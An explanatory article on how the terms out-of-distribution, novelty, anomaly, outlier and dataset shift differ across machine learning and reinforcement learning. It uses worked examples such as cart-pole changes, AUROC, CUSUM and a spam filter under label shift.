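# Out-of-distribution, novelty, anomaly and distribution shift: how the terms differ across machine learning and in reinforcement learning

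## Distributions, labels and the agent's loop

In machine learning, data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Data that come from that distribution, or are consistent with it, are in-distribution (ID). For example, a program that learned to sort daytime photographs may receive one taken at night, and a robot that learned to walk on carpet may step onto ice. Researchers also use the terms "novelty", "anomaly", "outlier" and "distribution shift" for such cases, but the meanings of these terms vary between research areas.

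Part of the trouble is that "distribution" can refer to inputs, labels or, for an agent, the situations its own actions bring about, and authors do not always say which they mean.

### Inputs and labels

The simplest case is a classifier, a program that maps an input X, such as a photograph, to a label Y, such as "cat". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a data distribution as a joint distribution P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every pair of an input and a label. Summing over the labels gives P(X), how often each input occurs, and summing over the inputs gives P(Y), how often each label occurs.

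A training set might contain 1,000 photographs, 900 taken by day and 100 at night, with cats and dogs equally common in both lights. If we record only the animal and the light for each photograph, the joint distribution has four entries: 0.45 for each animal by day and 0.05 for each at night.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the set and meaning of the labels stay the same. Suppose the camera is then moved to a site where 800 of the next 1,000 photographs are taken at night, and half the photographs are still cats, both by day and by night. The daytime entries fall to 0.10 each and the night-time entries rise to 0.40 each. The photographs look different, but one of the two labels is still correct for each of them.

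The formal condition in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is that P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, does not. The overall share of each label, P(Y), can still change under this condition. Suppose instead that cats had made up 80% of the night photographs in training and half of the daytime ones. The move to the darker site would then raise the share of cats from 53% to 74% without changing P(Y|X). Yang and colleagues' formula for a purely covariate change also requires P(Y) to stay the same, so it excludes this case.

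Semantic shift is a change in the labels, which in practice nearly always means that classes absent from training appear. If the next 1,000 photographs show 450 cats, 450 dogs and 100 foxes, P(fox) has risen from 0 to 0.1. A classifier with only two outputs will label every fox a cat or a dog, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. P(X) changes too, because pictures of foxes are new inputs. The two kinds of shift can also occur together, as with a fox at night, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes.

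### Performing well and raising an alarm

Researchers use "OOD" for two different aims. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates them with a driving system trained on sunny roads. When it snows, the system should still recognise cars. Performing well under changed conditions like these is OOD generalization, whether or not the system flags the change. When a deer walks into view and "deer" was not a training label, the system should decline to assign it to a known class, which is OOD detection.

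This example pairs generalization with covariate shift and detection with semantic shift, as is usual in image classification, but the definitions don't require this pairing. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also describes why detecting covariate shift can be useful. Performance may well drop at night even if all the categories are familiar, and someone would want to know about it.

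The two aims can conflict. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained the same small image network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. One copy got ordinary training. The other was also trained to spread its confidence evenly over the ten classes when shown extra images from outside the dataset, a method called "outlier exposure". The second copy was better at detecting new classes on most of the benchmarks, but its accuracy on inputs with covariate shift was worse by over 10%. The experiment used one network and one set of extra images, so the size of the loss may not carry over, but a loss is unsurprising for a method that rewards uncertainty on unfamiliar pictures. The claim that a method "improves OOD performance" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean better detection of new classes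 or better accuracy under covariate shift.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector turns each case into a single number, the score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Here are ten made-up scores, where higher means stranger. Five normal cases get 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five anomalous cases get 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. No threshold separates the two groups cleanly:

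| Threshold | Anomalous cases caught (true-positive rate) | Normal cases that set off an alarm (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.33 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC. The AUROC is easier to interpret as the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. The ten scores make 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The anomalous case scores higher in 22 of them (0.35 is below 0.40 and 0.70, and 0.60 is below 0.70), so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

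Real detectors sometimes perform close to chance. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a common detector could pick out dogs by measuring how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Its AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for dogs were similar to those for cats.

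An AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold. It also depends on which anomalous cases the tester chose. Without the cases at 0.35 and 0.60, the same detector would have an AUROC of 1.

The meaning of "false-positive rate" depends on which class counts as positive. Yang and colleagues count *normal* cases as positive, so their false positives are anomalies that the detector lets through. At a threshold of 0.75, the false-positive rate is 0 of 5 in the table and 2 of 5 in their convention. The AUROC is the same in both. Li and colleagues also report the rate of missed anomalies, with the threshold set so that 95% of normal images pass. Across 14 image models, it averaged over 60% for detectors that rely on the classifier's output scores. This figure is the share of OOD images that went undetected, not a rate of false alarms.

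### States, actions and what the agent receives

An agent's action affects the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier's answer does not affect which photograph arrives next. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error, and its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics (the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action), a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. At every step, the agent takes an action chosen by the policy, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the loop repeats.

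Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard simulation of a pole hinged on a cart, is a convenient example. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns +1. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12°, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

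*Contextualize Me* (2022), a study that varies the physical settings of such tasks, uses a default step of 0.02 seconds, so a full episode of 500 steps lasts ten seconds. If a detector checked every step and wrongly flagged one normal reading in five, as in the middle row of the table, it would raise about a hundred false alarms in an episode where nothing was wrong.

In plain cart-pole, the agent receives the state itself. In other tasks, it often receives an observation instead, which consists of sensor readings. Levine and colleagues model this case as a *partially observed* MDP, which adds a set of observations and a rule for how likely each observation is in each state. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) call that rule the observation mechanism and write it p(o|s) in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*.

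Their example shows why the distinction matters for detection. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera correctly reports "left" or "right". Later, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3, and someone has mirrored the camera. The camera's first report is "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so a detector that counts first observations would find no difference until the agent moved and the camera showed it moving the wrong way.

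### The states a policy reaches

The last concept is the state visitation distribution, which records how often a policy reaches each state. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the usual discounted form. Written out for a state s, with all probabilities taken under the policy π, it is

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …]

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the state one step later, and so on. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values add up to 1 over all states.

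An agent starts at a fork in a corridor. Its policy goes left with probability 0.9, so it reaches the left-hand cell in 90% of episodes, always at step 1, and never returns to it. With γ = 0.9, the cell's visitation is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. If training lowers the probability of going left to 0.4, the visitation drops to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036. This drop comes entirely from the change in policy, since the corridor, the effect of going left and the camera are the same as before.

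*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the same effect on a five-by-five grid with walls, a start and a goal. A random policy spreads its visits more evenly over the grid than a partly random expert policy does, though both move under the same rules. Levine and colleagues call the mismatch between training data and the states a new policy visits "distributional shift". The phrase therefore covers cases in which the environment has not changed.

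### Six changes to a balanced pole

Suppose an agent has learned to balance the pole under the standard settings, and then one thing changes. The six rows below give test cases for comparing the definitions, since the same change can be an anomaly under one set of definitions and ordinary under another. The force and gravity defaults come from *Contextualize Me*, the starting range and the rewards come from Gymnasium, and the remaining figures are invented.

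| Change | During training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The agent receives the exact pole angle | Each reading carries a random error of about 1°, so a lean of 2° may read as 3.2° |
| Stronger gravity | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| Larger starting angle | Up to 0.05 radians (2.9°) either way | Up to 0.10 radians (5.7°) either way |
| Weak motor | A push has a force of 10 | The same command yields a force of 7 |
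| Different reward | +1 for every step | 0 for every step, −1 for the step that ends in failure |
| Policy update | The cart is more than 1 unit from the centre in 2% of steps | The same cart, under the updated policy, is out there in 30% of steps |

Several rows have precedents in published tests. The survey of benchmarks in *DEEDEE* (2025) includes altered gravity in cart-pole, noisy and drifting sensors, and corrupted actions. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both Gaussian sensor noise and abrupt changes in physical properties such as actuator gain, the ratio of delivered to commanded force. However, it adds the noise to a recording of a clean run, so the agent never acts on the false readings. In the example here, the agent receives the noisy readings while it is acting, so it pushes in response to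 a lean that is partly sensor error, and the real pole moves differently as a result.

Changes to gravity or the motor are harder to notice from a single reading. A pole leaning 3° gives the same four numbers under stronger gravity as under the old gravity, and only the readings that follow differ. With the weak motor, a push on a cart at rest under an upright pole changes the cart's speed by 30% less than before.

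Whether a starting angle is out of distribution depends on which training range is the reference. Gymnasium's default range is ±0.05 radians and *Contextualize Me* lists ±0.10, so an episode starting at 0.08 radians is outside the training range of an agent trained with the first setting but inside that of an agent trained with the second.

If the policy stays fixed, the new reward does not change how the pole moves, but a run that fails at step 200 now scores −1 instead of 200. The agent's behaviour changes only if it continues learning.

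The policy update does not change the cart, the pole, the sensors or the reward. A detector fitted to the old runs may still flag a cart position of 1.5, because those runs contain hardly any readings near it.

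## Outlier, anomaly, novelty and dataset shift before 2017

Most of these words are older than deep learning, and each came from a different problem. Statisticians wrote about outliers because one bad measurement can distort an average. Engineers wrote about novelty because they had many recordings from healthy machines and hardly any from broken ones. But in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, Hodge and Austin (2004) found that many techniques were essentially the same despite having names such as outlier, novelty, anomaly and noise detection.

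The problems still differ in what the researcher has to work with and in what happens after a detection:

| Problem | Data available | Labels | Are unusual cases already in the data? | After detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | One dataset | None | Yes | Correct, delete or keep the case, depending on its cause |
| Anomaly detection | One dataset, or a training set and new data | None, normal cases only, or both kinds | Sometimes | Raise an alarm or investigate |
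| Novelty detection | A training set of normal cases, then new data | Normal cases only | No | Raise an alarm, or add the case to the model of what is normal |
| One-class classification | Examples of one class, then new data | That class only | No, or very few | Reject the case as outside the class |
| Open set recognition | Examples of several classes, then new data | One label per known class | No | Reject unknown classes and name the known ones |
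| Change-point detection | A series of readings in order | None | The change may be past or still to come | Estimate when it happened, then repair or refit |

### Outliers in a sample

Hodge and Austin begin with the statistician Frank Grubbs's 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs". Hawkins's 1980 definition adds a suspected cause. An outlier lies so far from the rest "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". Guidotti (2025) still teaches Hawkins's definition in the lecture slides *Anomaly & Outliers Detection*.

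These definitions can conflict. A very tall person in a population survey is an outlier by Grubbs's definition, but explaining the height doesn't require a second mechanism. Chance alone will also put about three of every 1,000 readings from a normal distribution (the bell curve) more than three standard deviations from the mean.

Either way, the outlier is already in the dataset, so it affects the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. In the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 50, the 50 raises the mean to 18 and the standard deviation to 17.9, so it lies only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. Without it, the other four readings have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which puts 50 about 49 standard deviations away. Grubbs's test includes the suspect value in the calculation, so its cut-off has to depend on the number of readings.

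How to handle an outlier depends on its cause. Hodge and Austin say a clerk should correct a typing error and an analyst should delete a faulty instrument reading, but an unusually tall person's height should stay in the data once someone has checked the measurement. An outlier that points to fraud or a failing aircraft engine should set off an alarm immediately.

### Anomalies and the notion of normal

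Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, define anomalies as patterns that do not fit "a well defined notion of normal behavior". They use "outlier" as a near-synonym, but they judge anomalies against a notion of normal that need not come from the same sample. That notion also depends on the field, so a small fluctuation may be an anomaly in a patient's temperature but normal in a share price.

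Their survey separates anomalies from noise by whether the analyst is interested in them. Jittery readings from an angle sensor would therefore be noise to someone studying how poles fall, but anomalies to the technician who maintains the sensor.

Chandola and colleagues distinguish three types of anomaly, and these names are still in common use:

- A **point anomaly** is a single record that is unusual relative to the rest of the data, such as a card payment far above a customer's normal spending.
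- A **contextual anomaly** is unusual only in its context. A customer who spends $100 a week, but $1,000 in Christmas week, spends $1,000 in a week in July.
- A **collective anomaly** is a group of related records that is unusual as a group. In a computer's log, a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer may each be unremarkable, but in that order they match a typical break-in followed by the copying of data.

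The types overlap because a point or collective anomaly can also depend on context. *A Formal Approach to Anomaly Detection* (2016) added a fourth type, the collective contextual anomaly, which includes the other three as special cases.

Chandola and colleagues also sort methods by the labels they require. Supervised methods learn from labeled examples of both normal and anomalous cases. Semisupervised methods use labels for normal cases only. Unsupervised methods need no training data, but they rely on normal cases being far more common than anomalies in the test data, and they raise many false alarms when this isn't true. The unsupervised setting is close to the outlier problem in statistics, and other authors call the semisupervised setting novelty detection.

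### Novelty, one class and open sets

Markou and Singh (2003), in *Novelty detection*, describe the task as identifying new or unknown data "that a machine learning system is not aware of during training". Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues (2014), in *A review of novelty detection*, define it as classifying test cases that "differ in some respect" from the training data. Both definitions assume a training set, with the novel cases arriving later. The phrase "in some respect" is broad enough to cover both a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier and a cat photographed in unfamiliar light.

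The approach suits critical machinery, where normal data are abundant. Hodge and Austin point out that deliberately damaging an aircraft engine to record a fault would be expensive.

An early version of scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide for users of that Python library, says that the training data contain outliers in outlier detection but not in novelty detection. This difference affects how extreme a value looks. In the five readings above, the value of 50 is 49 standard deviations out when measured against the clean data, but only 1.8 against the contaminated sample.

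Chandola and colleagues instead distinguish novelties from anomalies by what happens after detection. A novel pattern typically becomes part of the model of normal behaviour. For example, a new topic in a discussion group can become ordinary within days, whereas a bank does not want its detector to treat a type of fraud as normal because it has become frequent. So "novelty" can mean that the training data were clean, or that the new pattern is worth learning. The second meaning is closer to the later use of novelty as a reward for exploration in reinforcement learning.

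Moya and Hush coined the term "one-class classification" in 1996. It describes how the detector learns, and Pimentel and colleagues treat novelty detection as a form of it. One standard method fits the smallest sphere that contains the training examples and rejects anything outside it. A single stray example would enlarge the sphere, so the practical version lets a few training examples fall outside.

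A one-class detector trained on pets can reject a fox, but it can't tell a cat from a dog. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, wanted a system that does both. It learns several labelled classes, knowing that test inputs may come from classes nobody supplied in training, and it must name the known ones and reject the rest. They measured how far a test departs from the usual closed setting by its openness:

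openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes))

Target classes are those the system should recognise. A classifier trained on cats and dogs and tested on cats, dogs and foxes has an openness of 1 − √(4/5), or about 0.11. Replacing the foxes with 20 unfamiliar species raises the openness to 0.59. The formula only counts classes, so adding wolves to the test gives the same openness as adding teapots, although wolves are much harder to separate from dogs. "Open set recognition" has kept its meaning better than most of these terms, probably because its definition specifies both the labels and the required answer.

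### A change in a process over time

In the problems so far, a detector usually judges a record or a group of records. Change-point detection concerns a process that behaves one way up to some moment and differently afterwards. Factories needed this for quality control, and E. S. Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In today's notation, the version that looks for an increase is

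Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k), with S₀ = 0

Here xₜ is the reading at time t, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the cart's motor starts to lose a little strength during a run. At each push, a monitor records the shortfall between the force commanded and the force delivered. The shortfall normally averages 0 and varies between −2 and 2. With μ = 0, k = 0.5 and h = 3, five readings might give:

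| Step | Shortfall | Shortfall minus 0.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 (alarm) |

All five readings lie within the normal range, so a detector that only checked each one against that range would not flag any of them. The cumulative sum detects the change because the readings keep deviating in the same direction. A single reading of 2.0 followed by readings near zero would raise the sum to 1.5, and the sum would then fall back to zero.

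The floor at zero prevents a long run of low readings from building up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. Lowering h to 2.5 would bring the alarm forward to step 4 but would also cause more false alarms. Detection delay therefore matters here, unlike in a set of photographs with no time order.

Change-point detection and anomaly detection are not strictly separate. *Outlier Detection for Temporal Data* (Gupta et al., 2014) describes the analysis of outliers over time as closely related to change-point detection. The usual distinction is that an isolated odd reading is not a change point if the series returns to its earlier behaviour.

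### Dataset shift and its inconsistent names

Other researchers compared whole datasets to learn whether a classifier would still work on data with a different distribution from its training data. The book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2009), gave the subject its name.

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) still found the same basic idea under several labels, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They called this inconsistency "a disservice to the field". The problem was worse for "covariate shift", whose definitions contradicted each other. Most authors required P(Y|X) to stay the same, but a 2009 paper by Cieslak and Chawla (the latter also a co-author of the 2012 paper) required it to change.

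Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed that dataset shift should mean any difference between the joint distributions P(X,Y) in training and in use. They then divided it by cause and effect. In credit-card fraud, they argue, the customer's behaviour (X) determines whether there is fraud (Y). In medicine, the disease (Y) produces the symptoms (X). This gives three main types:

- In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The term applies only where X causes Y.
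- In **prior probability shift**, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, does not. The term applies only where Y causes X.
- In **concept shift**, the relation itself changes. Where X causes Y, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Where Y causes X, P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same.

For example, concept shift occurs when the same newsletters arrive in the same numbers but readers start to regard them as spam. If the mix of emails also changes, the case has no name of its own, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it impossible to solve at the time.

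They also distinguished the causes of shift from its types. For example, a lender learns whether a loan was repaid only for the applicants it approved, so its data has sample selection bias. This bias can cause covariate shift if approval depended only on the application details, and no shift if approval was random. A non-stationary environment, which differs between places or times, can cause any of the types.

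### A shift with no anomalous sample

Prior probability shift shows most clearly why dataset shift needed its own vocabulary. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on a balanced set, half of it spam, and then used where only 10% of messages are spam. Suppose the filter flags 90% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate mail, before and after. Per 1,000 messages:

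| | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 500 | 100 |
| Legitimate mail | 500 | 900 |
| Spam flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Legitimate mail flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Share of flagged messages that are spam | 90% | 50% |

Every message the filter processes after deployment is ordinary spam or ordinary mail, of a kind well represented in training. A perfect anomaly detector would flag none of them, yet half of the messages the filter marks as spam are now legitimate. The shift is visible only in the total number marked as spam, which is 180 instead of 500.

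The damage can be smaller. In one example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two bell-shaped classes centred on −1.5 and 1.5 start out equally common, and then the upper one rises to 80% of the data. The best dividing line moves from 0 to about −0.23 (taking their 0.5 as the variance). But the classes barely overlap, so keeping the old line gives an error rate of about 1.7%, compared with 1.3% for the new one.

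Raschka writes that P(Y|X) stays the same under this kind of shift, but the spam example contradicts this. If X is whether the filter flagged the message, P(spam|flagged) has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, so P(Y|X) has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the same mistake in their conclusions, although their formal definition holds P(X|Y) fixed. The mistaken version describes a kind of covariate shift, because P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over all inputs, and if P(Y|X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only when P(X) does. The conclusions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues also limit "dataset shift" to cases not covered by the other three types, although the body of the paper defines it as the general term.

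Assuming the wrong type of shift leads to wrong estimates. Tasche (2023) explains that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the new class proportions, so analysts must also make an assumption, typically either prior probability shift or covariate shift. Suppose the filter's owner knows only that it flagged 180 of 1,000 messages. If the filter still flags the same shares of spam and legitimate messages as in training, 100 of the messages were spam. If instead 90% of flagged and 10% of unflagged messages are still spam, as in training, 162 + 82 = 244 were spam. Someone has to read some of the messages to find out which assumption holds.

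Of these names, "covariate shift" is still used for cases where P(Y|X) stays fixed. "Prior probability shift" is now mostly called "label shift", and Tasche gives both names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had less success in replacing "concept drift" with "concept shift". Webb, Lee and colleagues (2018) kept both terms and used "concept shift" more broadly, for applying a model learned from one distribution to data from another.

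### The pole in the older terms

The older terms can be applied to the six changes to the balanced pole, although they were not defined for agents. In the dataset-shift column below, X is the current reading together with the agent's push. Y is the next reading, except in the reward row, where Y is the reward.

| Change | Type of anomaly | Type of dataset shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Collective: successive readings jump about, though each may lie in the usual range | No named type, since P(X) and P(Y\|X) both change |
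| Stronger gravity | Contextual: the next reading is odd given the previous one and the push | Concept shift over a single step |
| Larger starting angle | Contextual if clean runs reach such angles later on, otherwise point | Covariate shift |
| Weak motor | Contextual, as with gravity | Concept shift over a single step |
| Different reward | None in the readings | Concept shift, while the policy stays fixed |
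| Policy update | Point for a position hardly ever reached before, collective for the new frequencies | Covariate shift |

A change in the physics is pure concept shift only over a single step. Concept shift requires P(X) to stay the same, and a classifier can meet this condition because its answers don't affect the next input. Under stronger gravity, though, the pole falls faster, so the agent soon faces different angles and P(X) changes too. Within a few steps, the shift becomes the combined case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues left unnamed.

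## Out-of-distribution detection in image classification and the surveys that sorted the terms

Deep image classifiers made the old problem of unfamiliar inputs more urgent because they often assign a high probability to one label even when none fits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

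### A baseline built on the classifier's confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ]

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability as the detector's score and treated a low score as a sign that the input may be misclassified or out-of-distribution. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 1 and 0, the maximum softmax probability is 0.94. If they are 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 flags the input.

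The probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, so the network can't output "none of these". The detector works only if unfamiliar inputs produce probabilities that are more evenly spread than those for familiar inputs, which they often do. Even the noise that scored 91% was mostly separable from real digits, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the network gave the digits even higher scores.

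The question behind the method was broad: does a test example come from a different distribution from the training data? The tests covered images, text and speech, and in some of them the training labels still applied to the "out-of-distribution" examples:

| Training data | Counted as OOD | AUROC | Do the training labels still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | No |
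| MNIST digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | No |
| Messages on 15 topics | Messages on 5 other topics | 0.75 | No |
| Amateur film reviews, positive or negative | Snippets from professional film critics | 0.94 | Yes |
| Clean speech | The same speech with restaurant noise | 0.98 | Yes |
| Newspaper text, with a part of speech for each word | Blog text | 0.61 | Yes |

The last three rows show covariate shift, as later surveys define it. The work that launched OOD detection for deep networks therefore applied "OOD" to more than new classes.

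### How a second dataset came to mean "out of distribution"

Later work on images mostly kept one part of this design, training on one dataset and testing against another. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and used other image collections and synthetic noise as OOD data. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) trained on the same two datasets and took its OOD examples from datasets with different classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel had not used SVHN, but in 2021 Yang and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 against SVHN as their example of an OOD benchmark.

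The arrangement is convenient because the dataset an image comes from determines whether it is OOD, so nobody has to judge the images one by one. But two datasets differ in many ways at once. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, while SVHN contains digits on walls and doors. A detector could separate them by colour or texture without identifying what the pictures show.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives evidence that detectors rely on such differences. It tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. The newer detectors were better at flagging ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's own classes, than at flagging photographs of new classes, even when both were at similar visual distances from the training data. In one example, three detectors rated an ordinary image as more normal than 99%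 of the new-class photographs. After a modest visual change to the image, they rated it as more normal than only 84%, 62% and 61% of them, although the correct label and the classifier's answer were the same as before.

Different datasets can also contain the same image. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports a photograph that appears in both ImageNet and Places, a scene dataset that common benchmarks use as OOD data for ImageNet. These benchmarks label one copy ID and the other OOD, so a detector that uses only the image must get one of them wrong.

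### Five tasks and four questions

By 2021, anomaly, novelty, open-set, OOD and outlier detection had separate literatures with similar methods. Yang and colleagues grouped all five under the name "generalized OOD detection". In each task, some data count as in-distribution and the aim is to find departures from them. Four questions separate the tasks:

1. Is the departure a covariate shift or a semantic shift?
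2. Do the normal data contain one class or several?
3. Must the system still classify the normal cases?
4. Does the system receive all the data at once, or does it train first and meet the test cases later?

The answers are as follows, with anomaly detection split in two by the first question:

| Task | Shift to detect | Normal classes | Classify normal cases? | All data at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
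| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | Treated as one whole | No | No |
| Semantic anomaly detection | Semantic | One or several | No | No |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | One or several | No | No |
| Open set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | No |
| OOD detection | Semantic | Usually several | Yes, except in methods that only model density | No |
| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever the majority is | No | Yes |

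Anomaly detection starts from a definition of normal. For a "not-hotdog detector", Yang and colleagues say normal should be the single concept "hotdog", whether French or American. A steak is then a semantic anomaly. A sensory anomaly has the right subject but looks wrong, like a scratched part on an assembly line.

Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection have the same answers in the table, and Yang and colleagues treat them as one problem with different motives, since people usually look for novelties in order to learn from them. Open set recognition and OOD detection also match. They differ mainly by research habit:

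- Tests of open set recognition usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. Tests of OOD detection usually bring in other datasets whose classes do not overlap with the first.
- Open set recognition discourages extra training data, because such data can violate the conditions of its theoretical guarantees. This excludes outlier exposure.
- OOD detection covers more kinds of task, such as labelling an image that shows several objects.

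The table below uses MNIST to show how the terms differ. The set-ups for semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection come from Yang and colleagues. The OOD row uses Hendrycks and Gimpel's test of digits against letters, and the sensory row is made up for comparison. Each row gives the correct response to two images, a clear 7 and a blurred 3.

| Task | Normal data | Clear 7 | Blurred 3 |
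|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Clear images of all ten digits | Accept | Flag |
| Semantic anomaly or one-class novelty detection | Only 3s | Flag | Accept |
| Multi-class novelty detection | Digits 0 to 5 | Flag | Accept |
| Open set recognition | Digits 0 to 5 | Reject | Answer "3" |
| OOD detection | All ten digits, with letters as OOD | Answer "7" | Answer "3" |
| Outlier detection | A pile of clear 3s with a few other images mixed in | Flag | Flag, if it stands out enough |

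Whether the 7 is anomalous depends on what researchers define as normal. Those who report that a method "detects anomalies on MNIST" therefore have to say which digits they treated as normal and whether a change in appearance counted as an anomaly.

The framework fits outlier detection least well. In the other tasks, training establishes what is normal, but an outlier detector has to infer it from the same data it is checking for outliers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the task differs from the others in their framework, and they include it partly because the word "outlier" had long confused people.

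### Other surveys, other meanings

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted the same field differently, even though Yixuan Li co-wrote both surveys. They start from a dataset with N classes, of which the system trains on K. In open set recognition, the system must classify images from those K classes and detect images from the rest. Novelty detection is the case where K is 1. In OOD detection, all N classes usually count as normal, and the unfamiliar images come from another dataset.

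Salehi and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection from all of these tasks because its training data is unfiltered and may therefore contain anomalies. This is close to what the scikit-learn guide calls outlier detection. Yang and colleagues mention a version of this distinction in a remark but do not use it to separate their tasks. Their multi-class novelty detection, in which a model learns six digits without having to tell them apart, has no clear place in Salehi and colleagues' scheme.

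Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adopted a third set of definitions from an earlier review. They start from a distribution of normal cases, and their examples come from a system that should recognise horses:

- A zebra is an anomaly, because it comes from a different distribution.
- A Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier. It is a horse, but an improbable one.
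- A new breed of horse is a novelty, because the distribution of normal cases has itself changed and now covers a new region.
- Flowers are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on animals, because they belong to none of its classes.

| Term | Yang and colleagues | Salehi and colleagues | Hojjati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A departure from a predefined normality, in appearance or in class | A departure from normal, when the training data may already contain such cases | A case from a distribution other than the normal one |
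| Novelty | A case outside every training class | A case outside the single training class | A case from a new region of a changing normal distribution |
| Outlier | A case markedly different from the rest of a given dataset | Much the same as an anomaly | A low-probability case from the normal distribution |
| OOD | A case whose label is absent from training | A semantically different case, in practice from another dataset | A case outside all the labelled training classes |

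The definitions conflict most over "outlier". In the horse example, an OOD detector should accept a Falabella, but an outlier detector should flag it. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that outliers may come from sparse regions of the training distribution and need not indicate a shift. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, however, an outlier may well be a different animal, such as a zebra.

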